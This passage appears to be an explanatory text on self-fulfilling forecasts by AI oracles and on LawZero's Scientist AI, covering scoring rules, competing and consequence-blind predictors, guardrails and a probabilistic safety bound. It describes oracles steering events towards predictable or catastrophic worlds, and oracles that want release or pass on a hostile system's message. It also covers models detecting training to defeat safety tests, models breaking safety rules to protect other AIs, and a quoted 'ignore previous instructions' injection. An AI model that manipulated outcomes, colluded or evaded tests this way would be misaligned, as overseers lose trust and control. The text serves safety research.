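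If people's reactions change abruptly at some forecast value, there may be no single forecast that comes true. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, and crowd onto it otherwise. Every forecast below 50% then causes a jam and every other forecast prevents one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, solves this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. If the forecaster announces 49% on half of the days and 51% on the rest, jams occur on half of the days, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo proves that a learning program can always find forecasts that are accurate in this average sense, without knowing in advance how people will react.

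Self-consistent forecasts may still be useless. Suppose announcing a 50% chance of an event makes it 50% likely, while announcing 100% makes it certain. Both forecasts are self-consistent, but the 50% forecast doesn't help distinguish the days when the event happens from the days when it doesn't. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass very demanding tests of accuracy and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

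Modern work on performative prediction began with a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, which moved the problem from a single published number to machine-learning models that make predictions about many people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that such a model can reduce its error either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would better fit the data that its own use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data that its own use produces. Self-consistent answers are stable, but an oracle that seeks the best possible score after publication searches for optimal answers, which can be different.

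### The founder's question

Several answers may be self-consistent at once. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. A confident answer brings in money and effort, and a bleak one drives them away. Heitzig describes the reaction with the function

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

where g(p) is the chance of success after the oracle has announced p. At 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 one of the brackets is zero, so g(p) = p and the announcement comes true. The answer 0.8 is precarious. If the oracle announced 0.79, the chance would fall slightly below that, and repeated corrections would carry the forecast down to 0.1. From 0.81 they would carry it up to 0.9.

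Each of the three forecasts becomes correct once the founder and her investors have read it, so accuracy cannot determine which one the oracle should announce. Her company will probably fail if the oracle says 0.1 and succeed if it says 0.9. Choosing the number, by whatever rule, therefore means making a decision about her future, and her question gave no grounds for that decision. Choosing 0.9 because success is better requires judging the value of outcomes, and the people affected may disagree about that. Buyers and sellers of a share, for example, want opposite forecasts. As Rubi and Johannes observe, an oracle that picks the better forecast needs the same human values that its designers had hoped to leave out.

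They also argue that self-consistent answers will tend to look good to the people who read them, because a prophecy comes true only if its readers go along with it. The exception is when each reader gains by acting on bad news, for example by selling shares because everyone expects the market to fall.

### Why scoring for accuracy does not produce honest answers

An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication may choose none of the three self-consistent answers. The table gives the expected squared error of five forecasts, where lower is better. The errors are calculated from Heitzig's reaction function and do not come from his paper.

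| Forecast | Chance of success once announced | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If the oracle announces a success probability of 0, the startup still succeeds 5% of the time. The squared error is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.05. If the oracle announces 0.1, the startup succeeds 10% of the time and the average error is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The oracle scores best by falsely declaring that either failure or success is certain.

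When the true chance is q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures how wrong the forecast is, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster that cannot influence the event can reduce only the first term, so it reports q. Most research on scoring rules assumes this case, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). A forecaster with influence can also make the event more predictable, and for small lies the second term falls by much more than the first rises. Announcing 0.09 to the founder instead of 0.1 raises the first term by less than 0.00003 and lowers the second by about 0.004.

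Switching to another standard rule does not help. The logarithmic rule, also the usual measure in training language models, gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 or 1 that turns out wrong. On the same reaction function, the forecast with the best expected score under this rule is about 0.975, even though the true chance is about 0.94.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reactions under which the only self-consistent forecast does not score best. It also proves that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

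They also limit the size of the error. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast p differs from the true chance by at most L × |p − 0.5|, where L is the most the chance can move per point of change in the forecast. If a ten-point change moves the chance by at most two points, L is 0.2, and a forecast of 90% can be wrong by at most eight points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. Real readers do not react at random, so this average is only a rough guide, but it suggests the errors need not be tiny.

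For a very capable oracle, the incentive to give answers that make events more predictable is a bigger worry than the error itself. Rubi and Johannes note that human life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead or under a hostile system's control. A startup forecast gives an oracle little scope to bring about such a world, but the same scoring rule would apply to questions that give it more.

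### Remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive or the choice.

| Remedy | How it works | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special scoring rules | Penalise inaccuracy heavily enough to outweigh the gain from influence | Only two outcomes, and a known limit on influence | Extremely uneven penalties |
| Competing predictors | Score each forecast against a rival's | Predictors with the same information, and a user who controls the action | Tested only in a toy setting |
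| Blind predictors | Choose a forecast as if it had no effects | Training that produces this blindness | No known way to ensure it |
| Set-valued answers | Report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines | Good estimates of how people would react to answers they never receive | The set can be wide or full of gaps |

#### Scoring rules for yes-or-no questions

Special scoring rules exist for questions with two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) presents a model in which strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation, and gives a simple class of rules that do deter it. Oesterheld and colleagues cover a wider range of ways that events can respond to forecasts. If designers know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence the event, they can write a rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to the true probability as they like.

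The penalties under such a rule are very uneven. If L is 1 and the designers will tolerate an error of 0.01, Oesterheld and colleagues' formula penalizes a small error near 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. An oracle trained this way would have little reason to be accurate near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, such as a share price that rises, falls or stays level, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

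Even a successful rule would leave the founder's problem unsolved. It would bring the forecast close to one of the self-consistent answers, but it would still favour the highest or the lowest. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct rewards high probabilities, so the wording of the founder's question would decide whether her company survived. The oracle would announce roughly 0.9 if she asked for her chance of success, but it would also announce roughly 0.9 if she asked for her chance of failure, which means a success probability of roughly 0.1.

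#### Predictors in competition

People who control how they react to a forecast can ask what would happen under each possible reaction. The research group can ask how likely compound 417 is to work if the group tests it, and ask the same about compound 212. Once the group has committed to a compound, the forecast is much less able to affect the result.

But the forecasts now influence which compound the group picks. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains the problem with an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, and the same numbers work for the compounds. Suppose 417 has a 50% chance of working and 212 has a 25% chance. The group tests whichever compound the oracle rates higher and scores the forecast with the logarithmic rule, under which scores nearer zero are better. An honest oracle gets 417 tested and has an expected score of −0.69. An oracle that claims 417 has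 only a 20% chance gets 212 tested and has an expected score of −0.56, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The group never tests 417, so it never checks the false forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the group always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors and reward each with its own score minus its rival's. For each compound, the group believes the more favourable forecast. Suppose both predictors falsely give 417 a 20% chance. The group tests 212, the predictors score equally, and each earns zero. If either one gave an accurate forecast for 417 instead, the group would test 417, and that predictor would expect to beat its rival by about 0.22. Exaggeration fails too, because a predictor that gave 212 a 60% chance would get it tested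 and then lose to a rival that gave it 25%.

A predictor now gains no reward by steering the group towards a predictable trial, because doing so raises both scores equally. The two rewards always add up to zero, so the predictors also cannot gain jointly by colluding. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can work. This kind of honesty is therefore unlikely to appear unless designers build it in.

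The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities and care only about their scores, so it does not apply to two predictors that both want to be released. The list of actions also has to be detailed. If "test 417" doesn't specify the dose, a forecast could still push the group towards a dose whose result is easy to predict. A more detailed list is longer, but the group can search it by repeated halving, so finding the best of 1,024 actions takes about ten comparisons.

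Hudson tested the method in an invented environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded forecasts for their effect on the decision. With ordinary scoring, forecasts for chosen actions became more accurate. Forecasts across all actions improved at first but then became much worse, and the decision-maker's benefit levelled off. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. Zero-sum scoring also removed much of the manipulation from models that had already learned it.

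The method suits a research group that chooses its own tests. It helps the founder less, because she can ask about her chances with and without a new office but cannot control how her investors will feel after reading the reply.

#### Predictors blind to their own effects

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it chooses its forecasts without considering any of their effects. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has no incentive to steer events.

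Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that come close to this. The oracle holds its expectation of the outcome fixed while it chooses the forecast that best fits that expectation, then works out how people would react to the forecast, and repeats. On the founder's reaction function, a first forecast of 0.4 leads to 0.31, then 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, and the sequence settles at 0.1. Starting from 0.85, it would climb to 0.9. The final answer is honest, and the oracle does not select it for its score, which removes the incentive to favour predictable worlds. However, somebody has to choose the starting forecast, and the founder's future still depends on that choice.

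Rubi and Johannes suggest another version, in which the oracle predicts what would happen if readers saw a forecast from a simpler system instead of its own. If the simpler system always gave 0.4, the oracle would give the founder a forecast of 0.31. This produces a single answer with no circularity, but the answer describes a world in which her investors read 0.4. Predicting what would happen in a world with no oracle raises a different problem, because people in that world might build one and ask it the same question.

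Producing a blind oracle is the harder problem. Developers cannot use old records to tell a blind predictor from a manipulative one, or a counterfactual oracle from a factual one. Rubi and Johannes are somewhat optimistic because an oracle that reports its estimate needs fewer calculations than one that also works out which report would score best, and the extra calculations bring no reward during training. Suppose an event would have an 80% chance of happening if the oracle announced 80%, and a 30% chance if it announced 30%. An oracle that maximised its expected score would choose 80%, while one that only reported its estimates would have no preference between the two.

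Hudson lists ways manipulation could still arise. A system might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, or competition between companies might favour the oracle with the best record, even if it had improved that record by steering events. Rubi and Johannes conclude that full blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they do not know how to change training to make it more likely.

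#### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that answers influence people and tries to remove the oracle's choice among possible answers. His oracle reports a set of probabilities. Whichever part of the set readers adopt, the resulting probability of the event must also be in the set, and every probability in the set must result from readers adopting some part of it.

The oracle can build the set by starting with the baseline, the chance of success if it gives no answer, which is 0.40 in the founder's case. If she and her investors heard "0.40", the chance would become 0.31, so the oracle adds 0.31. Hearing "0.31" alone would lead to 0.23, and hearing both numbers would lead to 0.27, so it adds those as well. It continues like this and also includes any value that the numbers approach without reaching. The result is the *least fixed point*. It is fixed because working out the reactions again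 gives the same set, and least because every other set with this property contains it. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that it exists, since enlarging a set can only add to the possible reactions.

The answer can be much simpler if the oracle must report an unbroken interval. Heitzig proves that the interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that repeated forecasting would reach from there, provided two conditions hold. The event's chance must never jump or fall as the forecast rises, and announcing a range must never provoke a reaction outside the reactions to the single numbers in it. For a founder whose readers behaved this way, the interval would be 0.10 to 0.40.

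In Heitzig's worked example, wide ranges unsettle the founder and pull her chance of success back towards 0.40. When the oracle does not have to give an interval, its answer contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40. Heitzig attributes the gaps to the pull towards 0.40, which breaks his condition on ranges, but some gaps would appear without it. The answer includes 0.40 because that is her chance if the oracle stays silent. It cannot include anything between 0.31 and 0.40, because no reading of numbers up to 0.40 produces a chance above 0.31.

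The set also leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, since forecasts that start from 0.40 drift down and never reach them. Heitzig offers a more even-handed version that starts with the baseline and all three self-consistent answers and gives the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. If the founder heard that range, her chance of success would be about 0.41, so the answer would be correct, but she would learn very little from it.

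Designers choose between the two versions in advance, so the oracle has nothing to select, but its estimates still matter a great deal. If the baseline were 0.85 instead of 0.40, the interval for well-behaved readers would run from 0.85 to 0.90. People can check only the reaction to the answer they receive, and Heitzig leaves open how an oracle should estimate reactions to the other possible answers. A wrong baseline, whether accidental or deliberate, could turn a discouraging answer into an encouraging one. He offers the method as a possible tie-breaker for the Scientist AI. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), that system leaves the choice among self-fulfilling answers to a separate component with explicit, audited criteria.

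## Predictors trained without regard to consequences

The low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracle designs both start with a finished system that may have goals of its own and limit its answers or rewards. Armstrong and O'Rorke even assumed that the system wants to be released. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, hope instead to train a system, called the Scientist AI, that is unlikely to acquire goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presented the proposal, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026) gave a formal argument for its safety.

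According to the 2025 proposal, dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances (means of acting on the world). Boxing an oracle takes away most of its affordances but may leave its goals intact. The Scientist AI would also have few affordances, and its training is supposed to keep goals from forming.

Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two ordinary steps in building a chatbot. The model first learns to continue human writing, which is full of people who want things and protect themselves. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which favours answers that influence people. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, since no user had given them that goal. The Scientist AI changes both steps by marking the training text so that the system has no reason to imitate it, and by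 removing every reward that depends on an answer's effects.

### One question from raw text to released answer

Suppose the research group asks whether compound 417 would slow lung disease in a one-year trial. The numbers for this compound are invented.

Before training, a program sorts every source into one of two kinds of record, a step called *contextualization*. A record counts as a factual observation only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records who made a statement, where and when. For example, a reading from a lung-function test is an observation, while a press release becomes "The manufacturer stated in March 2025: compound 417 slows scarring", which is true even if the press release is false.

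The claim inside the record, that compound 417 slows scarring, becomes a *latent variable*, a statement whose truth the system must estimate. The system writes the claim in the same form as an observation, so the group can ask whether it is true instead of what a manufacturer would write about it. An ordinary language model learns from the press release how such texts continue. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding from the AI company Anthropic that training models on text about bad behaviour makes them more likely to behave that way.

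A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely any statement is, given the records. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability reached by updating an initial estimate (the prior) on all the evidence. Suppose the prior chance that 417 works is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the records are three times as likely to exist if it works as if it doesn't. The odds become 3 to 9, so the posterior is 25%. The press release barely changes the odds, because the manufacturer would probably have issued it either way.

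The Predictor's answer Q(y | x) approximates Pₙ(y | x), the posterior probability of statement y in context x after n records. Computing the posterior exactly would require weighing every possible causal account of the world, which no computer can do. The training loss measures how far Q is from the posterior, and is zero only if the two agree on every question.

The Predictor can answer directly or use a second learned component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might help. For compound 417, the Explainer might propose "417 blocks an enzyme that causes scarring in people". The Predictor gives this statement a 40% chance of being true. It then gives the compound a 55% chance of working if the statement is true and 5% if it is false, so the overall estimate is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 25%. In practice, the Predictor would average over several sets of statements, and the group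 could read the statements along with the answer. When a record reports a claim, one of the Explainer's proposals must be that the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to judge truth in fields where direct measurements are scarce.

Yudkowsky argues that a system must steer its own thinking to answer hard questions. This applies to the Explainer, which has to search for useful statements. The search need not be dangerous if training scores its results only on whether they bring the Predictor closer to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues would apply the same standard to any learned component that chooses which databases to search.

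Finally, ordinary program code called the *scaffold* decides whether to release the answer. Designers name a harmful event, H, and the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely H is if people receive the answer and if they receive nothing. This check is the *guardrail*. It calculates

rise = logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If the rise reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns the word "noprediction". Suppose H is a serious injury, and releasing the 25% estimate for compound 417 raises its chance from 0.100% to 0.101%. The rise is about 0.01. With α set at 0.5, the group gets its answer.

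LawZero gives an example of an answer that the guardrail withholds. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 10% (an invented figure), releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 1.35.

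The rule treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. If a doctor asks about a patient who is rapidly getting worse, withholding the answer may be riskier than giving it, and Bengio and colleagues note that such cases need a separate analysis. The same Predictor also produces both the answer and the estimate of its harm, so the guardrail is not an independent check. If the Predictor underestimated the danger of a toxin, the guardrail would allow an answer explaining how to make it. *AI Safety* therefore treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also has independent verification and operational controls.

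### What consequence-invariant training rules out

Consequence-invariant training uses no signal that depends on the real or predicted effects of the answers a system gives once deployed. This rule covers the loss, how training adjusts the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

| Training signal | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| How closely answers match the posterior from a fixed set of records | Yes |
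| Users' approval of the answers | No |
| How a stock performs after an investor buys it on the system's advice | No |
| The accuracy of each saved version's forecasts after publication | No |
| An overseer's estimate of how useful an answer will be later, as in MONA | No |
| A penalty for answers that are likely to cause harm | No |

The last row is there because a system that learns to avoid harmful outcomes has learned to choose its answers by their outcomes, which Bengio and colleagues want to prevent. They leave preventing harm to the guardrail, whose rule people can read and audit. They also exclude reinforcement learning whenever its reward depends on what happens in the world after an answer.

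The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its answers. It treats a released answer as an outside intervention, which can change its estimates of the future but not of the past. If researchers later observe an answer's effects, they can add them to the records for a new training run, but they cannot use them to reward the Predictor that gave the answer. The rule applies only to training, so it does not prevent the selection Hudson described, which occurs through competition between companies.

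#### The formal definition

The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. The possible futures can be rearranged in a way that leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike.

For example, a marker moves one step left or right along a numbered line on each turn, and people publish the Predictor's forecast of the next step. Any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true, so announcing a 70% chance of a step to the right makes the chance 70%. A Predictor that preferred the marker to be at +5 could forecast that a step to the right was likely whenever the marker was below +5, and that a step to the left was likely whenever it was above. All its forecasts would be correct, and the marker would drift to +5.

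Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged in this example, so an invariant Predictor that forecasts 70% right at −3 must forecast 70% left at +3. An invariant Predictor therefore cannot steer the marker towards +5, which would require forecasting "probably right" at both positions. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. The mirror image of a real disaster is hard to identify.

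They prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. They require only that training be symmetric, because a half-trained network has lopsided errors and so almost certainly lacks the symmetry itself. They concede that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that exactly how the formal definition relates to the informal rule remains open.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

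Removing a reward for harmful behaviour does not ensure that training never produces it by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to yield a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never answering at all. Their main theorem states that

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

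Both factors refer to *loss bands*, which are groups of Predictors with nearly the same training loss. Training starts from random parameters. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under that starting distribution. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band.

Here is an example with three bands. All the figures are invented, and the dangerous Predictors are counted per ten million.

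| Loss band | Dangerous at random | Dangerous after training | Increase | Share of trained Predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 1 times | 10% |
| Medium | 4 | 20 | 5 times | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 40 | 20 times | 60% |

R_shell is 4 in ten million, from the medium band, and C_bad is 20, from the low band. The bound is their product, 8 in a million. The true probability in this example is the average of the third column, weighted by the last column, or about 3 in a million. The bound is higher because it combines the worst figures from two bands.

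Every trained Predictor falls into some band, and in each band the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. As Bengio and colleagues write, the theorem is simple algebra once its premise is granted.

Like the bound for a short list of answers, mδ, this bound multiplies a small starting risk by the most that selection can increase it. Designers can count the answers on a list, but in practice they cannot compute C_bad or R_shell directly. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it allows a bound of 100%, for example when R_shell is 4 in ten million and C_bad is 2.5 million.

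### Whether the two factors are small

R_shell may be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. To cause it, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

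Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for a neural network, which uses the same parameters for every question. A network that treated calm wording as a sign of low risk could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one flaw. If one random network in a million had the flaw, R_shell would be at least about one in a million, which is small but far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They concede that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. They require training to give safety questions a minimum weight so that errors on them show up in the loss.

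The calm-wording flaw also shows how C_bad could be large. If training tends to favour simple rules, it would make this flaw more common, because "calm wording means low risk" is simple and usually right. This would happen even though nothing in the loss refers to consequences. Bengio and colleagues argue that any such concentration would have to be accidental, since training has no information about which Predictors are dangerous. That makes a large C_bad less likely, but the size of accidental effects is an empirical question.

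A related worry is that a network might develop an internal process with its own goal, which behaves well enough to keep the loss low. One reply is that such a process would have to show up in the Explainer's statements or keep making coordinated errors that the loss penalises. This only partly answers the worry, because a network may hold information that never appears in its statements (the problem of eliciting latent knowledge).

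A weaker result holds even if C_bad is not small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the Predictor eventually is too, although real training stops well before that limit.

Experiments could refute the premises more easily than confirm them. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would show that at least one factor is too large. But if 100 runs produced none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A strong guarantee would have to come from theory or much more efficient ways of sampling networks.

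### Whether the posterior recognises the harm

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates. If the records contain no evidence that compound 417 causes liver failure in people with a rare gene, the posterior will give that outcome a low probability. The guardrail will then release the recommendation, and the Predictor will not count as dangerous under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the data reveal the relevant hazards as a separate, unsettled question.

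An earlier guardrail result, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), bounds the real probability of harm instead. It considers a set of theories about the world, one of which is true. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

true chance of harm ≤ max over theories i of [P(i | data) × P(harm | theory i)] / (δ × P(true theory))

P(i | data) is the current weight of theory i, and P(true theory) is the true theory's weight before any data arrived. The proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting value. When this holds, dividing by that amount gives a figure at least as high as the true chance of harm, and taking the maximum over all the theories can only raise it.

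Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one theory has a weight of 99% and predicts no harm, while another has a weight of 1% and predicts a 10% chance of harm. The ordinary average is 0.1%. If δ is 5% and the true theory started with a weight of 20%, the limit is 0.001 / (0.05 × 0.2) = 10%. The guardrail would act on a risk 100 times the average estimate. If the true theory had started at one in a million, the formula would give a figure far above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Nobody knows the true theory's starting weight, and the result does not apply if that theory is missing from the set.

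The guardrail also judges answers one at a time, and small risks can add up, as they did when the hospital shut down both its generators. If 500 answers each raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and these increases added together, the total increase of 5 would turn a 0.1% chance of harm into about 13%, even though every answer was far below the threshold of 0.5. The June 2026 argument assumes that the posterior's whole series of released answers stays within A_safe. Bengio and colleagues say designers must check this for each deployment, and they suggest a risk budget shared among all the answers.

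### Whether anyone can build the marking system

The June 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Telling "Hello!" apart from a temperature reading is easy, but a laboratory's spreadsheet is harder to classify because it may contain measurements, corrected measurements and made-up numbers. If the program marks a forged reading for compound 417 as an observation, the Predictor will treat it as true. If the program marks every spreadsheet as a claim, the Predictor will have few facts against which to judge the rest.

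The published descriptions also leave the boundary between factual statements and claims unclear. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, while the formal paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as claims for the Predictor to assess. Treating statements as claims by default is safer, but it makes the Predictor depend more on inferring truth from what people say.

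The accuracy argument assumes that ability. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the records more simply than separate accounts of why each person said what they said. If 417 slows scarring, that one fact can explain similar reports from many laboratories. But a shared mistake can also explain them, as can a drug company that paid for all the studies. To test the assumption, they suggest asking about the same claim as a fact and as somebody's statement, and checking whether the answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. They would handle rare marking errors by checking the data and withholding more answers.

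The marking may also help against a common kind of attack on chatbots, which hides an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" in a document. The Scientist AI would record only that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, but an attacker could still target the marking program or flood the training data with false claims.

### Harms outside the argument

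The bound covers only dangerous behaviour that arises within the Predictor, not harm from honest, uncoordinated errors. If the Predictor overestimates compound 417 because the data are thin, the group loses its trial, and the theorem does not cover that loss. The argument also excludes harms that need only one mistake, because it depends on coordinated errors being rare.

The theorem does not cover misuse either. The guardrail might refuse the question about the toxin, but the theorem does not establish how reliably it would stop a determined poisoner, and anyone who controls the scaffold could remove the guardrail. Designers must also choose H. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining harm well enough to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think an imperfect definition is adequate here because H affects only the guardrail and the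 analysis, and training does not reward the Predictor for finding loopholes in it.

The argument does not cover agents built on the Predictor or several Predictors that interact. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm. These are large exclusions, since LawZero intends the Predictor to supervise other AI agents.

Independent criticism seems scarce so far. Heitzig accepts the aim of a predictor without goals but objects that the scaffold leaves room for choice when several answers are self-consistent, which a capable system could learn to exploit. His criticism does not address the bound itself, and outside researchers still need to check the estimates of C_bad and R_shell.

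### What LawZero has built and measured

The June 2026 paper reports no trained Predictor and no experiments. Its accuracy claims assume enough data and computing power, and it lists testing the marking system and the Predictor's caution as future work.

LawZero's published measurements concern existing language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and colleagues disturbed the internal signals of models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families while the models processed a chosen sentence. They either switched some signals off, as a common training technique called dropout does, or added random noise. When asked, the models could often identify the chosen sentence with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart. The researchers suggest that a model might use such cues to recognise when it is in training, which would weaken safety tests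 that depend on a model behaving the same way in training and in use. The result is not evidence that the Scientist AI works.

LawZero's funding has grown faster than its results. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported that Canada was committing C$150 million to the project and Germany €100 million.

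*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes LawZero as having a staff of about 40 who had not settled on a final product. Their immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The formal argument requires a Predictor that does not start from an ordinary pre-trained language model, since such a model has already learned to imitate people. If LawZero adapts an ordinary pre-trained model for its first guardrail, it could test whether the new training improves honesty. Bengio and colleagues say such experiments would be useful evidence, but the argument for a small C_bad × R_shell would not cover that guardrail.

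## Choosing which questions to ask

Every design described so far leaves people to choose the questions, and a bad choice can undo the design's protection. A counterfactual oracle can pass on a hostile system's message if someone asks it for a research paper from ten years in the future, and a one-bit oracle can do great harm if it has to choose between two dangerous plans. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Armstrong worked, once asked LessWrong's readers for suggestions in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*. One reader objected that no question is safe in itself, because its safety also depends on the oracle's design, goals, background knowledge and confinement, and on what people do with the answer. People therefore have to fit the question to the design, just as they have to fit the permitted list and the reward to it.

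### Four tests for a question

| Test | Question that fails | Question that passes |
|---|---|---|
| It is precisely specified | Is compound 417 any good? | Will compound 417 slow the loss of lung capacity by at least 20% in a one-year trial? |
| Someone can score the answer by the end of the episode | Will doctors still prescribe 417 in 2060? | Which of these five compounds will do best in this year's trial? |
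| The answer does not create its own truth | Will this bank suffer a run? | How much rain will fall on Saturday? |
| A wrong or hostile answer would do bounded damage | Should the ministry merge all its hospitals' record systems? | Which of these 32 screened compounds should the group test next? |

A precise question specifies an outcome, a date and a source. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for questions about 2026, gives "Will Congress do a good job?" as an example of what not to submit. A usable version asks whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, and a better one also names the source of the rating. Armstrong and O'Rourke require the same precision for a counterfactual oracle, because a program has to score the answer by itself after an erasure.

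A question can also be too precise. One entrant in Armstrong's 2019 contest for good questions had been a forecaster in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. He recalled a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters expected no lasting peace and gave a low probability, but the countries signed a treaty that broke down two days later. A perfect oracle would have answered "yes", which would have told very little to people who wanted to know about peace. He also warned against questions that are not precise enough. If someone asks whether a country will be "safe" in the asker's own sense of the word, the oracle has to predict the asker's opinion.

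People who propose questions for an oracle often forget to say how the answers would be scored. In *The NP genie* (2018), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson invited readers to suggest questions for an imaginary genie that can answer only by pointing to evidence anyone competent can check. After about thirty comments, he added a rule that proposers must explain how people would verify the answer, unless it was obvious. Armstrong had to add a similar rule in *Contest* after reading some of the entries, telling entrants to fix the length of the episode and say how they would calculate the outcome. Suggestions such as "What is good?" and "Can we trust you?" came with no way to do either. A formal proof is easier to score because a program can check it at once.

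To pass the third test, a low-bandwidth question should be top answer preserving or, better, have an answer that doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it. A counterfactual oracle can answer a question that fails this test, but its reply describes a world in which nobody reads the reply.

In his own sample entry for the fourth, Armstrong would ask which of his friends will surprise him most in the next fortnight and judge the result himself. He considered the risk low because none of his friends was especially important to the world and choosing among them let the oracle convey only about three bits of information.

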